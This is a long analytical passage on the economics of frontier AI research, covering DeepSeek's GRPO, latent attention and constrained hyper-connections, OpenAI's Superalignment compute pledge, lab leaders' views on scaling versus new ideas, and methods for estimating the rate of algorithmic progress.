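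Another reply is that better algorithms let labs run experiments with less computing. Whitfill and Wu answer that this saving cancels out, because labs use the same algorithms to train more capable models, and the experiments have to grow to match. A lab could avoid this for a time by keeping its models at a fixed level of capability and running experiments on them that need less and less computing.

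The estimates also treat all researchers as equally able. A lab with better researchers might need fewer experiments because its researchers choose better ones, even if hiring more people of the same ability would not help. This matters for the hiring contest of 2025, because offering one person $100 million makes little sense if the lab could get the same research from a hundred ordinary hires.

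The elasticity may matter less than people debating it suggest, at least for whether AI research can accelerate itself. Tadepalli assumes a baseline of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and finds that knowing the exact value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, while knowing how fast algorithms improve efficiency would remove 45%. But Tadepalli's elasticity is between AI and human labour, and the model leaves out compute for experiments, so this result doesn't rule out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were looking for.

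A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it is expensive, and suggest surveying managers as a cheaper substitute. Each manager would estimate how much more progress the lab would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Under the formula above, the product of the gains from the two separate doublings is exactly 2 when the elasticity is one, less than 2 for complements and more than 2 for substitutes. With equal weights, the product is 1.78 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.15 at an elasticity of 2.58. Managers are unlikely to estimate the gains precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so surveying them about ten times the compute would probably be more informative.

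### When inference does research work

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, now write much of the code, launch experiments and interpret the results. A lab's accounts list the chips that run these agents as compute, even though the agents do work that employees used to do. The split between researchers and compute therefore no longer cleanly separates thinking from running experiments.

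Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on compute, and then replaces $1 billion of staff time with AI agents that do the same work at the same cost. The staff share falls from 30% to 20%. An outsider would see a shift from staff to compute, although the lab is doing the same research.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but it does not give the share itself. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could now be anything from a small fraction of research compute to most of it. OpenAI cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own". In another post, OpenAI credits GPT‑5.6 Sol with autonomously completing several improvements to the efficiency of its own systems. That does not show whether agents can also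 invent important new methods.

Anthropic's figure for September 2026 is that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions. This does not mean that Claude did 90% of the research, or even of the programming work. The figure does not show who decided what to build, or how much time people spent giving instructions and checking results. It also counts a routine change the same as one that makes a new method work.

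The 90% figure for Claude's share of the code also doesn't mean that engineers write 90% less code. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, people would still be writing 4.5 times as much as the entire 2024 amount, which is hard to believe. Either Claude's share is closer to 98% or the two figures count different things.

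Code output has risen much faster than estimated productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

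Agents also change the question about elasticity, because labs now combine researchers, computing for agents and computing for experiments. Agents and experiments compete for the same chips. If an agent can write ten experiments in the time a researcher took to write one, the lab needs up to ten times as much computing to run them, unless the agent is also good at choosing which to skip. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on inference for research, so outsiders cannot yet estimate how well computing for agents replaces researchers or computing for experiments.

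Anthropic has begun to develop a better measure. According to Tadepalli, its staff sorted the company's model R&D into 378 task categories, weighted them by the time employees spent on each, and rated how automated each one was. Anthropic published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the automated work is writing code and how much is deciding which experiments to run.

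## New methods in released models and what labs say about their priorities

When a lab publishes a new method, outsiders learn that it did exploratory research, which no company lists separately in its accounts. Three methods from DeepSeek, for reinforcement learning, attention, and the connections between a model's layers, show what such research involves and how it turns into scaling.

### Group-based reinforcement learning

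A reinforcement learning algorithm makes a language model's better answers more likely. To do this, it must estimate each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer was than expected. PPO, the older standard algorithm, gets the expected reward from a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. This second model uses a lot of memory and compute, and it is hard to train because it must predict the reward at every token, although the reward usually comes only at the end.

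Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of the second model. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose a model answers a math question four times and gets it right once. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. The algorithm limits how far one update can go and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. If all four answers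 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method needs many answers per question because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a lot of weight. One right answer out of 64 has an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right.

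Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 64 answers per question and about 144,000 questions. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Its score on a Chinese math test not used in this training rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

Reinforcement learning for language models already existed, but GRPO was new in not needing the second model. DeepSeek then applied GRPO at larger scale, using it for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and again for the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For the later model, it trained separate specialists in areas such as math and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all.

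By September 2026, DeepSeek no longer considered its post-training methods new. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that the real changes were in the data. The team built automated systems to generate tasks and steadily increased the number of tasks and attempts. The extra attempts are scaling. Developing a better way to generate tasks is research if "algorithm" includes data recipes, so DeepSeek's description probably understates how much research it did.

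### Multi-head latent attention

Attention has many "heads" that work in parallel, and each head needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The key helps determine whether the token is relevant, and the value holds the information to pass on. The model stores these lists to avoid recomputing them. With long texts, they can fill a chip's memory and limit how many customers the chip can serve at once.

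DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of the token, *h*, by a learned matrix to get a vector of only 512 numbers, *c* = *W*₁*h*.
2. It stores *c*, along with 64 numbers that encode the token's position.
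3. When a later token needs the keys and values, the model can recover them with two more learned matrices, as *W*₂*c* and *W*₃*c*.

This takes 576 numbers, or one 57th of the original amount. The model can also skip rebuilding the keys. A head computes relevance by multiplying a key by a "query" vector *q* from the current token, and *q*ᵀ(*W*₂*c*) equals (*W*₂ᵀ*q*)ᵀ*c*, so the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors. The usual way of encoding position would break this shortcut because it rotates each key by an amount that depends on its place in the text, so position gets its own 64 numbers.

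The 57-fold saving is relative to a design that many developers had already abandoned. A common alternative lets groups of heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, only 3.6 times as many as with DeepSeek's method. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token across all layers, compared with 516 for Llama-3.1 405B, which shares keys and values in this way. For a text of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 gigabytes and Llama-3.1 405B about 52.

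The saving also depends on the hardware. According to *GQLA* (2026), when eight chips split the attention heads, each chip still has to hold the full compressed store, which takes 1,152 bytes per token per layer. A grouped version that can be divided among the chips takes only 640 bytes on each chip.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 and used it in the larger V3. Moonshot AI, a rival Chinese lab, then used it in a still larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes K3 as using latent attention in 24 layers and Moonshot's own design in 69. By then DeepSeek had moved to other methods. V4 merges the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers. V4.1-Flash's main store takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as the first DeepSeek model's.

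DeepSeek therefore kept researching the same problem after it had a solution that worked at scale. Most of the benefit is cheaper inference, so anyone who measures algorithmic progress only by training compute will largely miss it.

### Mixing signals between layers

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running signal and passes the sum to the next layer. The original signal gets through unchanged, which helps keep training stable in models with many layers. Hyper-connections, which other researchers published in 2024, replace the single signal with several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them:

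*X*ₗ₊₁ = *BX*ₗ + *CF*(*AX*ₗ)

*X*ₗ holds the streams before layer *l*, and *F* is the layer's own calculation. *A* sets what the layer reads, *C* sets where its output goes, and *B* mixes the streams. Most of the improvement comes from *B*, but so does the instability, because the signal goes through another *B* at every layer. If each *B* amplified the signal by 10%, 84 of them would amplify it 3,000-fold. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports measured peaks of about that size in a 27-billion-parameter model whose loss jumped partway through training.

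They constrained *B* so that it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the total stays the same. For example, if two streams carry 10 and 2 and the mix is 70/30, the new values are 7.6 and 4.4, which also add up to 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds for any number of layers. In practice, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting matrix meets the constraint only approximately, but this method cut the peak from about 3,000 to 1.6.

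| 27-billion-parameter model | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connections | 43.8 | 59.0 |
| Hyper-connections | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| Constrained version | 51.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement in scores came from the earlier idea. DeepSeek made it stable enough for large models, which added 6.7% to training time. The advantage shrank only slightly as Xie and colleagues scaled their models from 3 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek then used the method in the largest V4 model, which has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest one tested. Its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

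That was a real risk, although DeepSeek limited it elsewhere by keeping many components it had already tested. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the architecture "bold" and says that keeping those components made the design rather complicated. It also says the team doesn't really understand why two of the tricks it used to stabilise training work.

### What the papers leave out

None of these papers reports what the research cost. In one run, Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which would have cost less than $30,000 at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. But they also mention "in-house large-scale training experiments" without describing them, and those could have cost far more than everything the paper describes. Readers also can't tell how many other designs the team tried first.

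Labs also choose what to publish. Publishing a success can attract researchers and customers, but companies have little reason to write up most of their dead ends, especially if it saves a rival the trouble of finding them. Shao and colleagues did report a failure, finding that training on scientific papers brought no notable improvement on the math tests they used.

Closed labs reveal much less about their methods. OpenAI, for example, did not publish a full recipe for its first reasoning model, o1. A count of published methods would therefore make DeepSeek look more inventive than OpenAI even if OpenAI did ten times as much research. Published methods can prove that a lab does exploratory research, but a lab that publishes none may still do a lot of it.

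### Do labs with less compute take more risks?

In its essay on whether smaller labs can keep up, Epoch AI doubts that small labs gain an advantage by taking more risks on new algorithms. It describes the common argument that small labs have to take these risks because they can't outspend their rivals, while large labs stick to proven methods because a failed run would cost them so much. But larger labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

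The argument about failed runs is incomplete, because the benefits of success also grow with the size of the run. Suppose a new method has a 90% chance of saving 30% of a run's cost and a 10% chance of wasting the whole run. The expected saving is 17%, or $0.85 million on a $5 million run and $85 million on a $500 million run. If a $2 million test would show whether the method works, a large lab planning the $500 million run should pay for it. For a small lab planning the $5 million run, the test would cost more than the method is likely to save. Small labs may therefore use more untested methods in their final runs, but large labs can afford to investigate more ideas.

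Large labs have other reasons for caution. They may get only one chance a year to train a model at the largest scale, and a delay could lose them customers. A manager may also care more about avoiding a $500 million failure than about the average result.

A shortage of chips explains some of DeepSeek's methods better than others. GRPO and latent attention both save memory, as one would expect from a lab short of chips. The constrained connections make training slightly slower in return for a better model, so scarcity explains them less well. DeepSeek also usually tested its methods first, trying GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and latent attention in V2 before using them in V3. Kimi K3 is another example of a smaller lab using an unusual architecture in a very large model. But all these examples come from labs that publish their architectures, and outsiders don't know how unusual OpenAI's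 and Anthropic's are.

Older evidence points the other way. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, about three times as often as OpenAI's. Google had also led in training compute for much of the 2010s, so having the most compute didn't stop it from looking for new methods. This doesn't show that compute caused the inventions, since Google also employed many researchers and the experiments behind the transformer were cheap. Now that the largest labs publish less, it is harder to check whether the companies with the most compute still look for new methods.

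### What lab leaders say

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast that about half of its effort goes to scaling and half to innovation. He expected human-level general AI to require both.

This is one of the few numbers any leader has given, but "effort" could mean people, compute or money. The earlier hypothetical lab spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on compute. If half of its staff budget but only a tenth of its compute budget goes to new methods, it spends $2.2 billion on them, or 22% of the total. Its chief executive could still honestly say that half of the lab's effort goes to innovation. Hassabis also has an interest in the answer, because Google has its own chips and a large research staff. A future that requires both would suit Google better than it would suit most of its rivals.

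In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that another age of research was beginning. He thought that making models 100 times larger would help but not transform what they can do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, though he did not say publicly what it was.

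Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has far less money than the largest labs. If scale decided everything, his company would have little chance, so he has a strong interest in persuading investors and researchers that ideas matter more. He could still be right, and he knows the case for scaling well because he helped lead OpenAI through its years of rapid scaling.

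Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still believed, as he had in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including compute, plenty of good data, long training and an objective that can scale. He has a financial interest in scaling, since Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing.

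Labs' spending in 2026 shows no shift away from scaling. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was nearly four times what it was a year earlier. This doesn't refute Sutskever, because he was talking about what would produce the next big advance, and because the bill covered experiments as well as larger training runs.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once stated an allocation specific enough that outsiders might have hoped to check it. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. The team's goal was to work out within that time how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

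Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company, and presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before.

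These are two different promises. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured $5 billion of compute by July 2023. A fifth of that, spread over four years, is $250 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so keeping the original promise would have taken 5% of that year's spending. Under the later wording, OpenAI would have had to spend at least $1 billion on compute for safety in 2024 alone, but work by many teams could have counted towards it.

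The evidence that Superalignment got less compute than OpenAI promised is fairly strong, since Leike's public complaint agrees with several anonymous accounts. Former employees may have had grievances, but OpenAI never published what an outsider would need to check the pledge: how much compute it had secured, how it would count the team's use, and how much the team received each year. Since outsiders couldn't verify even a promise this specific, a general statement about "half our effort" is best treated as a description of priorities, not as data about spending.

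### Companies founded on other methods

Investors have also backed companies that set out to do something other than build larger versions of existing language models.

| Company | Approach | Known funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $3 billion by November 2025 | None published by then |
| AMI Labs | Models that learn to predict how the world behaves | About $1 billion in March 2026 | Still starting out when it raised the money |
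| Liquid AI | Small models that use little memory | $250 million in December 2024 | Released open models for phones and laptops in 2025 |
| Inception | Text models that refine many tokens at once | $50 million in November 2025 | Released fast coding models in 2025 |

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. Liquid AI and Inception make the more modest bet that a different architecture can do similar work faster or with less memory. They also have products that customers can test, while the two companies with the most money had the least to show when they raised it. Investors in those two were probably betting on well-known founders as much as on particular methods.

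These four funding totals add up to about $4.3 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Outside money has overwhelmingly gone to companies that scale language models. Part of what investors give Anthropic or OpenAI pays for exploratory research, so this imbalance doesn't mean that investors reject new methods.

Sutskever argued in the same interview that the gap in research is smaller than the gap in funding, because large labs spend so much on serving customers and product work. As a rough check, Anthropic's accounts show that its compute for training, research and internal use cost about $1 billion a month in the first half of 2026. Safe Superintelligence's entire $3 billion would cover about three months of that. If only a tenth of Anthropic's amount went to exploratory research, though, the same $3 billion would last two and a half years.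 Sutskever's argument therefore depends on how much the large labs spend on exploratory research, which they don't publish.

Earlier research companies have a mixed record. Vicarious, founded in 2010 to build AI inspired by the brain, never had a major commercial success, and an Alphabet company bought it in 2022. DeepMind, also founded in 2010, took about a decade to produce AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes and became very useful to biologists. An investor who judged DeepMind by its products after two or three years would have badly underestimated it, so the newer companies' lack of many results so far is weak evidence against their methods.

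## How algorithmic progress is measured

A published method shows that a lab did research, but it doesn't show how much the method helped. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Most estimates put this fall at a factor of two to ten per year, though a few are far outside that range.

### The compute-equivalent gain

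The basic unit of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach and colleagues define in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a function *f* of compute. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance and the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain at *C* is *f*(*C*).

Suppose an old recipe needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new recipe needs 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The gain is a factor of 4, so a lab that switches can reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute. If the gain is the same at every scale, the lab can instead use the same compute as before and reach the loss that the old recipe would have reached with four times as much.

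The definition uses a function instead of a single number because the gain may vary with scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes two ways to compare the algorithms of 2020 and 2024. The first measures how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match a 2024 model, and the second measures how much less the 2024 algorithms would need to match a 2020 model. If the newer algorithms save 90% of the compute at the 2024 model's performance but only half at the 2020 model's, the first method gives a gain of 10 and the second a gain of 2.

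Many researchers report progress as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the required compute to fall by half. A halving time of *h* months means it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) each year, which is a factor of 2 for 12 months and 4 for six months.

### Retraining models to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new models and count the operations each needs to reach the same score. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared newer models with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Each model had to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images.

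"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) compares how much training compute image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model. For each later model, it multiplies the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet, a 2019 model, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes and each pass took half as many operations. The required compute fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain.

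This method avoids guessing a model's training compute or assuming the shape of a scaling law, but the result still depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models two- to fourfold but made little difference to their final accuracy.

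The measured rate depends even more on the task. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 model's score three years later with 61 times less compute. The 44-fold figure is good evidence about image classification, but it isn't a rate for AI in general.

Dollar costs can't replace FLOP as a measure of algorithmic progress, because they also reflect newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the cost of training a classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold over four years.

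### Fitting a trend to many models

Training models with outdated methods at today's largest scale would be extremely expensive, so most later estimates rely on existing models. Researchers collect results for many models, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and data, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity growth as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

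*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the approach to ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold reduction per year, and that algorithms had contributed roughly as much to progress as compute had. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4 to 25 months, so it is compatible with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining.

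The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the loss on standard collections of text. They started with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and added a time trend:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*ᵅ) × *e*^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*ᵝ) × *e*^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

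*L* is the loss, *E* its lower limit, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *Y* the publication date and *Y*₀ a reference year. The two exponential terms extend an ordinary scaling law so that, for the same model size and amount of training data, a model published later has a lower loss. *a* and *b* determine how much lower.

In the fit, each parameter becomes more useful at a rate of *a*/*α* a year and each token at a rate of *b*/*β*. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the required compute falls at the sum of these rates. If parameters became twice as useful every 24 months and tokens every 12 months, that would make one and a half doublings a year, and the required compute would halve every eight months.

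Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation on how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same range, a factor of two to six a year.

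Ho and colleagues also wrote that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have, a figure that other papers often quote. This doesn't quite match their halving time of 8.4 months, which gives about a 7,400-fold gain in nine years and takes ten years to reach 22,000. They also report a faster halving time of 7.8 months, the median across their ten best versions of the equation, but even at that rate a 22,000-fold gain takes 9.4 years.

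The annual rate implied by this total depends on the years it covers. A gain of 22,000 times works out to a factor of 3.0 a year over nine years, but only 2.5 over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the period for which Gundlach and colleagues quote it. The total is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues point out that they didn't observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little under two thirds of the combined growth. A different method, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added, attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms.

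### When compute and algorithms improve together

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted trend can mislead because labs adopted better algorithms and larger budgets in the same years. If both had grown at perfectly steady rates, no regression could separate their effects. The estimate therefore relies on models that depart from the trend, such as small models published late.

The regression equation assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms in any given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that departures from this assumption aren't random. A lab can learn from small experiments how good its algorithms are before it chooses a model size and an amount of training data. The regression can then attribute an effect of algorithms to data, or the reverse.

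The error can go in either direction. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression overestimates the value of data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If those labs use less data because their algorithms make up for it, the regression overestimates the rate of progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

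Whitfill's first guess is that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. The rate is the yearly trend in the loss divided by the exponent *β*, which measures how much extra data helps. Ho and colleagues found a *β* of about 0.04, but experiments that held the algorithms fixed gave 0.37, which is about nine times as large. Suppose the loss falls by 4% a year when data stays the same. Matching that fall would take 2.7 times as much data if *β* is 0.04, but only 11% more if *β* is 0.37.

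The division by nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not to the yearly factor of 2.7. The corrected yearly factor would be about 1.12, and the halving time would be more than six years. The 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to threefold.

This correction is probably much too big. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues generally left the floor *E* out of their fits because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. Their exponent therefore describes how fast the whole loss falls, while the experimental exponent of 0.37 describes only the part above the floor. For Chinchilla, that part was 0.157 out of a total of 1.974, so an exponent of 0.37 on it works out to at most 0.03 on the whole loss, which is close to 0.04. A threefold gain in nine years is also hard to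 reconcile with the transformer's 61-fold gain in translation, which Hernandez and Brown calculated for two specific models without fitting a trend.

The bias is still a good objection to nearly every estimate based on existing models. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where a lab's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its algorithms.

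### Falling prices

A third approach tracks how much it costs to get a given score from a finished model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a test. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted this equation:

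ln(*price*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *β*₂*t*

Here *s* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *t* is time, so *β*₂ measures how fast the price of a fixed score changes. The main results use only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones. The price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or because competition cuts profits. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so no one can charge much more than the cost of running them. The price of reaching a fixed GPQA score with these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, so a test that cost $10 would cost $2.17 a year later. The paper assumes that cheaper hardware alone would have brought it down to $7, which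 leaves a factor of 3.2 for algorithms (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). The factor for competition mathematics is almost the same, 3.3.

The hardware adjustment may be slightly off, since the title of its source gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Using that figure would lower the $10 cost to $7.69 and leave a factor of 3.5 for algorithms. The choice of models affects the result far more. When the regression includes all open-weight models, the price of a fixed GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the assumed fall in hardware costs. That leaves a factor of 0.85 for algorithms, which would imply that they became slightly less efficient. Many models in the wider sample were optimised for something else, such as speed, but the estimate is still fragile because it depends so much on which models are included.

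Tracking the price of a given score measures the efficiency of inference, while the other approaches measure the efficiency of training. The two can move in opposite directions. When a developer trains a small model on extra text to make it cheap to run, the price of a given score falls, although the training algorithm is no better.

### The newest estimates

Recent estimates try to cover what models can do as well as how well they predict text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They used families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with more compute when the algorithms stay the same. This partly avoids the problem that Whitfill raised.

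One study modelled capability as *k* ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. *k* averaged 0.168 across model families, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of better algorithms and data therefore improved capability as much as multiplying training compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. However, each family had only four models, and the result depends heavily on which family is used to estimate *k*. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

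Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured a model's performance by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. They found algorithmic progress of about a factor of 3.5 a year. They warn that their estimate of how much compute helps is based on only two model families.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 16× to 60× a year. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached, which later developers can often do with little compute by training on a stronger model's outputs.

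Fitting a trend to only a few models can also produce absurd rates. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year. OpenAI was probably just more efficient than xAI when the two models came out.

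| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of a GPQA score, open models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of task completed | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Capability score, catch-up only | 16–60 | 2–200 |

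Epoch AI reports the last range as the author's 80% interval around an overall guess of 20. The ranges come from different kinds of calculation, so their widths aren't strictly comparable.

People who combine such estimates also disagree. In an informal 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led two of the studies in the table, guessed a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting post-training. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In three years, a developer could match today's model with a sixteenth of the compute if the rate is 2.5 a year, or a thousandth if it is 10.

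Some evidence suggests slower progress than any of these. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that developers could expect from a given pretraining budget. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but mathematics scores at a given budget kept rising. If progress is this uneven, a single yearly factor depends mostly on which tests are averaged.

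The lower rates, around 3, are better supported for pretraining because they draw on many models over a long period. But the data from Ho and colleagues ends before reasoning models appeared, so these rates could be too low for recent years. The higher rates cover recent models, but over a short period and with poor information about training compute.

### Stability, new abilities and reasoning

All these methods compare models that someone managed to train, so they undercount improvements that make training more reliable. Suppose two of every three large runs fail with an old optimiser and none fail with a new one, while a successful run takes the same compute with either. The compute-equivalent gain is 1, even though the lab's expected bill falls by up to two thirds. Hernandez and Brown list this focus on the final run among their study's main limitations. They also tried to train one of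 their image classifiers without batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and couldn't get it to learn at all, so no finite gain describes the difference.

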